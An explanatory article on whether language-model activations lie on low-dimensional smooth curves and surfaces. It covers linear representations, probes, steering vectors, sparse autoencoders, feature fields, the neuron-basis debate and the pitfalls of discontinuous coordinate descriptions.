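# Whether low-dimensional smooth parameterisations faithfully describe AI internal representations

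## What does it mean to describe activations by a few continuous coordinates?

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. The list at one layer for one input is called an activation vector, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each number. Interpretability researchers study how trained networks work internally, including what these points represent. They often assume that the points for a given concept, such as the day of the week or temperature, lie on a line, a loop or a curved sheet. One or two continuously varying numbers, called coordinates, would then be enough to give any point's position on that shape.

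### Activation vectors and directions

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called the token embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer then reads from a running activation vector, the residual stream, through a linear projection and adds its own output back in. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual axes have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.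 A researcher who wants to find a concept in the residual stream therefore has to look for directions or shapes, since there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to have a meaning on its own.

The simplest candidate is a direction. In word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" lands close to the vector for "queen", as if there were one direction for gender and another for royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned this intuition into a general formula. If W₁, W₂ and so on are fixed directions, one per feature (their word for an interpretable property of the input), and x₁, x₂ and so on measure how strongly each feature is present, then the activation vector is

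x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

This is the linear representation hypothesis. A model seems to need far more features than it has dimensions, and the same work proposes that it fits them in through superposition. A high-dimensional space has room for many almost perpendicular directions, so a network can represent extra features if it tolerates some interference between them. In one small experiment, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but began to store more of them on overlapping directions when they were rarely active.

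"Linear" has more than one meaning in this research. *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, concedes that the formula above conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. The notes describe the second idea as much more fundamental. If some features turned out to need several dimensions, most interpretability work could adapt, but if features did not add, it would be "back to the drawing board". Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims. An offset between two words, a linear readout, a sum of feature directions and a subspace are different mathematical objects, and evidence about one does not automatically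 apply to another.

So a curved representation is not necessarily a counterexample to linearity. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circular arrangements of weekdays and months in real language models. They consider these circles linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear only in that one dimension is not enough.

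### Curves and surfaces in activation space

A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of a fixed dimension when viewed closely enough. A short enough stretch of a circle looks like a straight line, and a small enough patch of a sphere looks like a plane. A figure of eight is not a manifold, because its crossing point looks like a cross at any magnification.

Describing such a set by coordinates requires a smooth parameterisation, which is a differentiable map φ from k coordinates to points in the d-dimensional activation space, where k is much smaller than d and the outputs cover the set. Differentiable means, roughly, that a small change in the coordinates moves the activation a small distance in a predictable direction. The features of the linear representation hypothesis are the special case φ(t) = tW, with a single coordinate t and a straight path. The set's intrinsic dimension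 is the number of coordinates needed to move around within it. Its embedding dimension, which some papers call "extrinsic dimension", is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains it.

For example, we can number the days of the week from j = 0 for Monday to j = 6 for Sunday and place each one on a circle of radius 1 at the angle 2πj/7, which gives it the position (cos 2πj/7, sin 2πj/7). Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), about 51 degrees around the circle, and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday are both 0.87 from Monday, as they should be in a cycle. Evenly spacing the days along a straight line would put Sunday much farther from Monday than Tuesday is. One number, the angle, fixes any position on the circle, so the intrinsic dimension is one, but the embedding dimension is two because no straight line passes through three points of a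 circle.

Moving this circle into a real activation space changes very little. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, give 4,096 as the dimension of the vectors in Mistral 7B, an open language model. Choose two perpendicular directions u and v of length 1 in that space, a centre b and a radius r, and set

φ(θ) = b + r cos θ · u + r sin θ · v.

The output is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the single coordinate θ determines all of them.

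The example also shows how following a curve differs from moving in a straight direction. On the unit circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is inside the circle, 0.78 from the nearest point on it, and corresponds to no day. The midpoint of the arc from Monday to Thursday falls between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Engels and colleagues offer a criterion for counting this as one two-dimensional feature rather than two one-dimensional ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together. The two coordinates of a circle meet neither condition. They are not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. They are also active together, because both are well away from zero for most days.

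Infinitely many smooth curves pass through the seven points for the days of the week, so choosing a circle is a claim about what lies between them. Anthropic suggests that if a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a continuous representation. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) formalises the requirement by assuming a continuous one-to-one map from the possible values of a concept to directions in activation space. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the representation must then have the same topology as the concept, so an interval of values gives a curve, a cycle gives a loop, and seven separate values give seven separate points.

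Their condition is weaker than a smooth parameterisation because a continuous curve may have corners. It also does not require the loop to be round or flat, and the weekday and month loops in Mistral 7B bend out of the plane when plotted in three dimensions. Roundness is not always meaningful either. Yao and colleagues point out that an invertible linear change of coordinates preserves the dimension of a subspace but not angles or lengths. Such a change can turn the weekday circle into an ellipse without altering its intrinsic or embedding dimension. Claims about how many coordinates a concept needs therefore hold up better under such changes than claims about its exact shape.

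### Where the idea came from

Statisticians applied this idea to data well before anyone applied it to the insides of language models. The manifold hypothesis holds that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) gives the standard example of photographs of one object under different lighting and from different camera positions. Each photograph contains a huge number of pixel values, but only a few physical quantities vary between photographs, so the images form a low-dimensional set. That set is usually curved. Principal component analysis (PCA) works poorly on curved sets because it finds the flat subspace that captures the most variation, so researchers developed a separate family of manifold-learning methods.

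The survey *Manifold learning* (2023) notes that the assumption is testable in principle, but the available tests are not yet practical because they require quantities that are usually unknown, such as the manifold's dimension, volume and reach (a measure of how sharply it bends or how nearly it touches itself). Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, say that real data are more likely to lie near several manifolds than near one.

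Activation vectors are also high-dimensional data, so it was natural to apply the manifold hypothesis to them, but its original justification does not carry over. That justification relied on continuous changes, such as the movement of a camera, whereas the input to a language model is a sequence of tokens from a finite list. Robinson and colleagues see no prior reason for the token embeddings, which training can place almost anywhere, to form a manifold.

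Neuroscience supplied another precedent, the population code, in which each neuron responds most strongly to some range of a quantity and the joint activity of many neurons with overlapping ranges gives the value. The best-known case is place cells in the mammalian brain, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. As an animal walks along a corridor, its position is a single number, but the joint activity of its place cells traces a curve through a space with one dimension per neuron. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) compare place cells with a language model that tracks its position in a line of text.

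Some researchers use the word "manifold" without claiming that it is literally correct. In the first footnote of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe the word as "partly convention" and "partly hope". They observe curved, low-dimensional structures on which representations appear to lie. They adopt the strict mathematical definition as a working assumption and leave open whether real representations satisfy it.

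### Three separate claims

Talk of manifolds in neural networks can mean several things that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the component of the activation vector that encodes a single concept, such as the weekday or the temperature, lies on a smooth curve or surface. Bhalla and colleagues generalise the formula for directions to include this. They write an activation vector as a sum of points, one from the manifold of each concept that is present. The linear representation hypothesis is the case in which every manifold is a straight ray. They present this as a model to reason with and do not assert that networks fit the model.

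The claim that all the activation vectors at a layer lie on one smooth low-dimensional set is much stronger than the claim about single concepts, which doesn't imply it and if anything counts against it. If weekdays contribute a circle and temperatures a curve, an activation that involves only a weekday needs one coordinate, and an activation that involves both needs two. Different tokens involve different concepts out of thousands, so the number of coordinates changes from token to token, whereas a manifold has one fixed dimension. Robinson and colleagues tested the token embeddings of four open language models and found statistically significant departures from a manifold of limited curvature in all four. This is evidence against the claim about the whole space, at least at the network's first layer, but the weekdays alone may still form a loop in later layers.

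The remaining claim, about behaviour, is that the network's output changes smoothly as the activation moves along the curve. Geometry alone cannot show whether this is true. A curve may be visible in the activations but play no part in the computation. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found the numbers from 0 to 100 arranged in a U shape in a language model, then established that this arrangement was not causal. Even if a network uses a curve, its output could switch abruptly from one answer to another somewhere along it, because the later layers can treat neighbouring points differently.

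### Four tests of faithfulness

Researchers repeatedly use four tests to judge whether a description by a few coordinates is faithful to the network, and a description can pass some and fail others.

The most familiar test is fit. One fits the curve to some activations and measures how far held-out activations lie from it. Holding data out matters because a flexible enough curve can pass through any finite set of points. Robinson and colleagues similarly complain that manifold-learning algorithms return some smooth structure whether or not the data come from one. The fit of a shape is also easily confused with the accuracy of a readout. Gurnee and colleagues could predict the number of characters in a line almost perfectly with a linear probe, although the activations followed a twisting curve through several dimensions.

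A description should also preserve neighbourhoods, so nearby coordinates should give nearby activations, and nearby activations should have nearby coordinates. Numbering the weekdays from 0 to 6 along a line fails the second requirement, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but sit at opposite ends of the line. Modell and colleagues ran a simple check of this kind on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, measured each point's distance from the year 1900 along these links, and compared the resulting order with the calendar. The rank correlation was above 0.99 by one standard measure and 0.97 by another, where 1 means identical order. The check tests only order, so a curve could pass it even if the 1920s were bunched together and the 1950s stretched out.

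To test whether the coordinates bear on behaviour, a researcher can change an activation during a run and observe what the network then does. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a small example. The company trained a network to predict the next image in a simulation of a car in a valley, and the network's vectors for different car positions formed a string-like curve. When the researchers moved an activation along a curve fitted to these vectors, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it along a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled on the way, and sometimes the car jumped to an unrelated place where the line crossed the curve. A toy network with one physical variable is about the easiest setting for this test, so the example is more useful for illustrating the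 test than for supporting claims about language models.

Finally, descriptions differ in coverage, the share of the activation they account for. A loop may capture nearly everything about the weekday but account for only a small part of the whole vector, which also carries the topic, the grammar and much else. Even for a single concept, Anthropic warns against assuming that the remaining components are noise when a manifold looks clean in its first few principal components. Those remaining components may give the points their correct distances from one another. The same notes suggest how much of a whole model could remain unexplained. Anthropic had used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as sums of learned directions, to extract 13 million features from one of its language models, including features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods. The model could also answer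 questions about individual coffee shops and street intersections there, so Anthropic inferred that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found.

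## What do interpretability methods assume about the shape of activations?

Every method for reading or changing activations works only if the activations have a suitable shape, but researchers often don't state this condition. Bhalla and colleagues list three assumptions of the linear representation hypothesis: an activation vector is a sum of concept directions, a linear map can recover any concept's value from it, and vector arithmetic is enough to change that value. Sparse autoencoders rely on the first assumption, linear probes on the second, and steering vectors on the third.

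### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a concept's value y from an activation vector x with the formula

y ≈ w · x + b,

where a researcher fits the direction w and the number b to labelled examples. The dot product w · x measures how far x extends along w, so the probe gives the same answer for all activations on a flat sheet perpendicular to w. It assumes that the value rises steadily along one direction, and that this direction is the same for every input. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a simple and boring technique that works.

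The assumption concerns only w, however. Activations can do anything in the remaining directions without affecting the probe, so an accurate probe does not show that they lie on a line. Take a helix (the shape of a coiled spring) given by

φ(t) = (0.1t, cos t, sin t),

with t running from 0 to 4π, which makes two full turns. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 gives t exactly, so a linear probe has an R² of 1, where R² is the share of the variation in y that the probe explains. But the direction it reads accounts for only about 12% of the variance of the points, and the coil accounts for the rest. Gurnee and colleagues' character-count probe, with an R² of 0.985, is a real case of the same thing.

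A space with thousands of dimensions makes this even easier. If the average activations for 50 different values are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some linear probe can fit any labelling of those averages exactly, even a scrambled one. Testing on new examples of the same 50 values doesn't help much, because their activations fall near the same averages.

A poor probe fit is just as inconclusive, because the activations may still determine the variable exactly. A weekday's position on the circle determines the day, but the best linear readout of the numbers 0 to 6 from that position has an R² of only 0.66. Two linear probes, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine, recover the position perfectly. Seven linear classifiers, one per day, also identify every day correctly, because each day's point lies farther along its own direction than any other day's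 point does.

### Steering vectors

To steer with a vector, a researcher replaces an activation x with x + αv, where v is a fixed vector and α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v by taking the average activation on one set of prompts and subtracting the average on a contrasting set. The method assumes that a given displacement has the same meaning wherever it starts, which is true in a flat space but not on a curve.

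On the weekday circle, the displacement from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives roughly (−1.3, 1.2) instead of Friday. That point is well outside the circle, and the nearest point on the circle lies between Wednesday and Thursday, so the vector for "one day later" has moved the activation slightly backwards in the week. A rotation by 51 degrees about the centre takes every day to the next. This rotation is a linear map of the plane, but adding a single fixed vector cannot reproduce it.

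Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so a steering vector can be reliable near the place where a researcher estimated it and wrong elsewhere. Using a good probe's direction as the steering vector does not solve the problem. Starting at the helix's point for t = 0 and moving along the probe's direction until the probe correctly outputs π leads to (0.31, 1, 0), but the helix's point for t = π is (0.31, −1, 0), two units away.

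### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering vectors require a researcher to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a whole dictionary of directions without labels. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. In the form that Bhalla and colleagues give, with E for the encoder matrix and D for the decoder matrix, an SAE consists of

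- an encoder, z = ReLU(xE)
- a decoder, x̂ = zD
- a loss to minimise in training, ‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z).

The encoder turns the d numbers in x into c numbers, where c is usually much larger than d, and the ReLU function replaces the negative ones with zero. The resulting code z gives the strength of each feature. Each row of D is a direction of length 1, and the decoder adds up these directions, weighted by the entries of z. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes with many non-zero entries, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some versions replace the penalty with a limit of k non-zero entries.

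Since no entry of z is negative, the reconstruction from two active features lies in the flat wedge between their directions, and the reconstruction from three lies in a flat-sided cone. An SAE can therefore produce only points in a huge collection of such wedges and cones, all meeting at the origin. This assumes that the activations are flat in pieces, but not that they form a manifold of one fixed dimension, because the number of active features can change between inputs. Enough flat pieces can approximate any curve, and trained SAEs do spread curves over many partly overlapping features. Even a circle centred on the origin, which lies in a plane, needs at least three directions, because non-negative combinations of two directions cover only part of the plane.

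### Subspace swaps

Causal methods test whether part of an activation carries a variable by transplanting that part from one run of the network to another. Suppose a researcher suspects that k perpendicular directions of length 1, the rows of a matrix V, hold the weekday. She runs the model on a prompt about Monday and on a similar prompt about Thursday, then replaces the Monday run's component in this subspace with the Thursday run's:

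x_new = x_Mon − x_Mon VᵀV + x_Thu VᵀV.

If the model now answers as though the day were Thursday and nothing else in the answer changes, that is evidence that the subspace encodes the weekday. Distributed alignment search, a widely used version of the method, finds the subspace by using optimisation to learn a rotation of the activation space.

These swaps assume that the variable occupies the same flat subspace for every input, and that the network still works normally when the part of an activation inside the subspace comes from one input and the part outside it comes from another. They assume nothing about the shape inside the subspace, so a swap could succeed whether the weekdays form a line, a circle or seven scattered points. Because the transplanted component always comes from a real run, an ordinary swap cannot show how the network would treat a point between two days. Replacing the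 rotation with a non-linear map would let the variable occupy a curved set, but if the map is unrestricted, a successful swap may reveal little about the network.

| Method | Assumed dimension | Assumed curvature | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | One for each value it reads | None along the probe's direction, anything elsewhere | Global: one direction for all inputs |
| Steering vector | One | None | Global, though often accurate only locally |
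| Sparse autoencoder | The number of active features, which varies by input | None within each piece | A global dictionary, with a local choice of active features |
| Subspace swap | A fixed k | Anything inside a flat subspace | Global: one subspace for all inputs |

### The additive mixture of manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues call their sum of points from concept manifolds the additive mixture of manifolds. Each concept i has a manifold of possible values and a smooth map fᵢ that places those values in activation space. An activation vector is then

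x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ),

where the sum runs over the few concepts present in the input and mᵢ is the current value of concept i.

The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray. The value mᵢ is then a single non-negative number tᵢ, and fᵢ(tᵢ) = tᵢWᵢ for some fixed direction Wᵢ. The sum becomes x = Σ tᵢWᵢ, which is the formula for directions. The formal definition requires bounded manifolds, so each ray must stop at some maximum strength. An SAE works backwards from x, using the rows of D as estimates of the directions Wᵢ and the code z as an estimate of the strengths tᵢ.

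For a curved concept, the map takes the form

fᵢ(θ) = γᵢ(θ)Vᵢ + bᵢ.

Here θ stands for the intrinsic coordinates, γᵢ maps them to a shape in kᵢ dimensions, and Vᵢ and bᵢ position that shape in the activation space. For weekdays, θ is one angle, γᵢ(θ) is a point on a circle, and kᵢ is 2. Superposition begins when the kᵢ add up to more than d, so the room a concept takes up depends on its embedding dimension kᵢ, not its intrinsic dimension. A thousand concepts with one intrinsic coordinate each would fit into the 4,096 dimensions of Mistral 7B as straight lines. If each one curved through six dimensions, they would need 6,000 and would have to overlap.

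The model is more permissive than the linear representation hypothesis, but it still requires the weekday term to be the same whatever else the text is about. If the circle were larger in questions about dates than in stories, a sum of separate terms could not describe it. It may also be impossible to recover the separate terms from their sum. Two circles of radius 1 in perpendicular planes add up to a torus, on which every point comes from exactly one pair of values. If the circles share a plane, their sum fills a disc of radius 2, and almost every point in it comes from two different pairs. In that case, knowing that each concept lies on a smooth curve is not enough to determine the concepts' values.

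### Feature fields

In all of these cases the represented value is a number or a point. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, consider networks that represent an entire function. For example, a network that represents uncertainty about the day might represent a degree of belief for every point in the week, and a game-playing network might represent a value for every position on the board. "Feature field" is their term for a function-valued feature defined over a manifold or another topological space.

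Yocum and colleagues' method, linear field probing, extends the linear probe. An ordinary linear probe uses one vector w to read one number, w · x, from an activation vector x. A linear field probe has a vector w(p) for every point p of the underlying space, and its reading at p is w(p) · x. Together, the vectors w(p) form a copy of the underlying space inside activation space. Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of this copy fully determines which functions the network can represent in a linearly readable way.

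If the days of the week lie on the circle w(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ), an activation with coordinates (a, b) represents the function a cos θ + b sin θ, which always has one peak and a trough directly opposite. Such a function can express "probably Wednesday", but not "Monday or Thursday, but nothing in between". Adding the coordinates cos 2θ and sin 2θ makes functions with two peaks possible and bends the circle into four dimensions. A curve may therefore twist through more dimensions than its topology requires because this lets activations represent functions with more peaks.

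Feature fields also complicate the idea that activations should stay on the curve. In this example, the circle consists of readout vectors, while the activations can be anywhere in the plane. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is close to the circle's centre and doesn't correspond to any single day, but interpreted as a field it represents a weak belief centred between Tuesday and Wednesday. It is an empirical question whether such points represent uncertainty or nothing meaningful in a real network. Yocum and colleagues report evidence that feature fields with various topologies emerge in transformers.

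### Are directions enough?

Many researchers would keep directions as the basic unit and treat circles and surfaces as an extension. Anthropic, for example, holds that most interpretability work could adapt to multi-dimensional features, provided that features still add. Directions are easy to find and apply, and they can still capture any curved structure. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that if an SAE reconstructs activations well, its codes must preserve the activations' geometry.

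They nevertheless argue that geometric objects should be the basic units of interpretability, because a dictionary can preserve a curve without making it visible. In their view, this explains several known problems with SAEs. Training an SAE twice can give different features, as one would expect if many sets of directions cover the same curve equally well. Steering with a single feature often fails, perhaps because it pushes the activation off the curve. People who label features one at a time may miss what a group of them means together. This one explanation covers all three problems, but each could have other causes. An SAE that had learned poor features would also vary between runs and steer badly.

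In practice, the two sides disagree less than this suggests. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the same research, describes directions as partial views of a curved structure and considers them useful as long as researchers remember their limits. A defender of directions could accept that and still doubt that looking for the whole curve is worth the effort. Whether it is depends mostly on whether the curve allows better prediction and control than the directions.

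### Are single neurons the right unit?

Another group of researchers wants to return to the network's own neurons. In a transformer, these are the hidden units of the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a single neuron's contribution always lies on one straight line. If many neurons respond to different days, with overlapping ranges, their contributions can add up to a loop. Legible neurons are therefore compatible with curved representations, and three of the researchers who, with Bhalla, argue for geometric objects also signed Goodfire's technical paper in favour of neurons.

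Interpretability researchers had largely moved on from neurons because so many looked polysemantic, responding to unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped propose that explanation, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it was mostly wrong. He now thinks that neurons usually start by detecting one concept and then come to detect related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes.

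Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 with later improvements in architecture, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% are in the retrained version. The evidence for language models is more preliminary. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing.

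In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The blogger thezvi, who considers the work important but overhyped, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses the same model both times. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model used in the 2023 project. That is still a large change, but it reflects both better tools and a different standard for what counts as one meaning.

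Nanda objects to that standard. He called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The Hindustan Times reports that he also doubts anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. A neuron for pointed objects might have a quite different role when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This objection would apply even if every neuron had a clear meaning on its own.

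One way to make the standard less subjective is to consider what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. By this measure, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

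Even if individual neurons are interpretable, there may be too many to follow. Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter for any one token. In its test on a model that routes each token to a few blocks of neurons, keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models needed when allowed the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

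## What goes wrong when a description is discontinuous?

A smooth parameterisation maps coordinates to activations. Researchers usually also need the reverse map, because they start with an activation and want to know its coordinates. The reverse map can be discontinuous even when the shape is smooth.

### The seam

Numbering the weekdays from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 can give wrong answers in arithmetic. The average of Sunday and Monday is (6 + 0)/2 = 3, which is Thursday. On the weekday circle, Thursday is exactly opposite the midpoint between Sunday and Monday, so the error is as large as possible.

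The error comes from a seam, a place where neighbouring points on the circle get very different numbers. If time runs continuously, the number rises from 0 towards 7 during the week and then drops back to 0. The moments just before and after the drop lie at almost the same point on the circle, but their numbers differ by almost 7. The formula for the opposite direction, which turns an angle into a point on the circle, is smooth everywhere, so it causes no such error.

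Starting the week on Wednesday would move the jump in the numbering but not remove it. Any labelling of the circle by single numbers either jumps somewhere or gives the same number to two moments half a week apart. To see why, suppose a function f gives every point on the circle a number without any jumps, and consider the difference between the numbers at opposite points, f(θ) − f(θ + π). Half a turn swaps the two points, so it reverses the sign of the difference. Since the difference varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere along the way, and there two opposite points share a number.

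Describing the circle with two numbers, the cosine and sine of the angle, avoids the seam. Another way is to cover the circle with overlapping arcs and give each arc its own coordinate. Mathematicians define manifolds this way, using coordinates that each need to work only on one patch. A seam is therefore a fault in the description and does not show that the activations fail to form a manifold.

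Strictly speaking, a numbering of seven isolated points can't be discontinuous, because there is nothing between them. The seam matters when someone averages two codes, interpolates between them or subtracts them to measure an error. Sparse autoencoder codes also jump, and a network's output can change sharply along a smooth curve, but these have other causes.

### Rotations in three dimensions

A discontinuous description causes measurable harm when a network has to output the coordinates itself, as many vision and graphics networks do when they estimate an object's rotation. *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Barnes and colleagues, 2018) treats a representation as a pair of maps, g and f. The map g turns each rotation into a list of numbers, and f turns the list back into the rotation, so f(g(x)) = x. The paper calls the representation continuous if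 g is continuous.

The set of rotations in three dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of three. People commonly describe a rotation by three Euler angles, which are successive turns about chosen axes. These angles have the same seam as the weekday circle. Quaternions, which use four numbers, also jump. In the formula that Zhou and colleagues examine, one component of the unit quaternion flips from 1 to −1 as a turn about the vertical axis passes through 180 degrees.

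No choice of three or four numbers can describe all rotations without a discontinuity. The rotations have the same topology as three-dimensional real projective space, which fits into five-dimensional flat space without tearing or overlapping itself, but not into four dimensions or fewer. Zhou and colleagues constructed continuous representations with five and six numbers. A rotation matrix has three columns of three numbers, and the six-number version keeps only the first two columns because they determine the third. To decode the six numbers, one scales the first column to length 1, removes the part of the second that lies along the first, scales what remains to length 1, and computes the third column as the cross product of the other two.

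One experiment measured the effect on learning by training a small network to encode rotations in each representation, while a fixed formula did the decoding. Mean errors were up to 14 times higher for the discontinuous representations than for the continuous ones, which use five or six numbers. Most errors with the discontinuous representations were below 25 degrees, but some reached 180 degrees. With the continuous ones, no error exceeded 2 degrees.

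A seam should produce this pattern of mostly small errors and a few enormous ones. The training loss compared rotations, not codes, so it did not penalise a code for landing on the wrong side of the seam. But the network computes a continuous function, so its output cannot jump from 2π to 0 and must fall steeply between them. Inputs in the narrow band where it falls get intermediate values such as π, which decode to completely wrong rotations. Comparing the codes directly can be worse. *On Representation of 3D Rotation in the Context of Deep Learning* (2024) explains that an almost correct answer on the other side of the seam then counts as a large error, and training keeps pushing the network towards worse values.

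Some continuous descriptions work better than others. When the task was to estimate how a cloud of points representing an aeroplane had been turned, the five-number version did worse than the six-number one, though still better than the discontinuous ones. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the projection used to reduce six numbers to five distorts the training signal.

Extra dimensions don't always remove a discontinuity. Xiang and Li (2020), in *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, point out that symmetry in the input can change the topology of the problem. A plain ruler, for example, looks the same after half a turn, but the cosine and sine of its angle change sign. If a network has to report the angle as a cosine and a sine, the correct answer must therefore jump somewhere as the ruler turns. Doubling the angle before taking the cosine and sine removes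 this jump.

These experiments imposed a code on the network's output, whereas a language model learns its own internal representation of weekdays. They are therefore at most weak evidence that a network free to learn its own representation would avoid discontinuities. They are more relevant to researchers who train a second network to compress activations into a few coordinates. If the activations form a loop and the compressed code is a single number, the second network will reconstruct some activations badly, however long it is trained.

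### Dimension without continuity

If a researcher allows arbitrary jumps to make a description shorter, the number of coordinates no longer means anything.

Alternating the digits of two numbers between 0 and 1 combines them into one number. For example, 0.1234 and 0.5678 become 0.15263748, and reading every other digit recovers both. One number is therefore enough to describe a point in a square, and the same method would combine all 4,096 numbers of a Mistral 7B activation vector into one. If a description only had to let us recover the original numbers, the whole activation space would count as one-dimensional.

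However, the packing can give nearby points very different codes. If the second number is zero, lowering the first from 0.5000 to 0.4999 changes the code from 0.5000 to 0.40909090, a change roughly 900 times as large. A smaller step doesn't shrink the jump, because a first number of 0.49999999 also gives a code of about 0.4091. Decoding has the same problem. The code 0.50000000 stands for the point (0.5, 0), but 0.49999999 stands for (0.4999, 0.9999), on the opposite side of the square.

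Packing a vector's coordinates into one number doesn't reduce the information needed to describe it. At four digits per coordinate, the single number for a Mistral 7B vector would need 16,384 digits, as many as its 4,096 original coordinates combined.

Georg Cantor proved in 1877 that the points of a line segment can be matched one-to-one with the points of a square. This seemed to make dimension meaningless, but his matching was not continuous. In 1890 Giuseppe Peano found a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square, but it visits some points more than once. L. E. J. Brouwer's 1911 theorem, now called invariance of dimension, implies that no one-to-one matching between flat spaces of different dimensions can be continuous in both directions. Saying that a concept needs one coordinate, or two, therefore describes the concept's representation only if the description is continuous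 in both directions.

### Why smoothness alone is too weak

Requiring the map from coordinates to activations to be smooth rules out both digit packing and Peano's curve, because a smooth curve covers no area. But researchers see only a finite sample of points from an activation space, and a smooth curve can be drawn through any finite sample.

The construction takes one line. Given activation vectors p₁ to pₙ, let

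φ(t) = Σⱼ pⱼ · Πₘ≠ⱼ (t − m)/(j − m),

where j and m run from 1 to n. When t = 1, the product is 1 for p₁ and 0 for every other vector, so the curve is at p₁. When t = 2 it is at p₂, and so on. Each coordinate of φ is a polynomial, so the curve is as smooth as a curve can be. Ten thousand activations from unrelated texts would fit it with zero error and a single coordinate, in any order one likes. A perfect fit to the data that a researcher used to draw the curve is consequently no evidence about intrinsic dimension.

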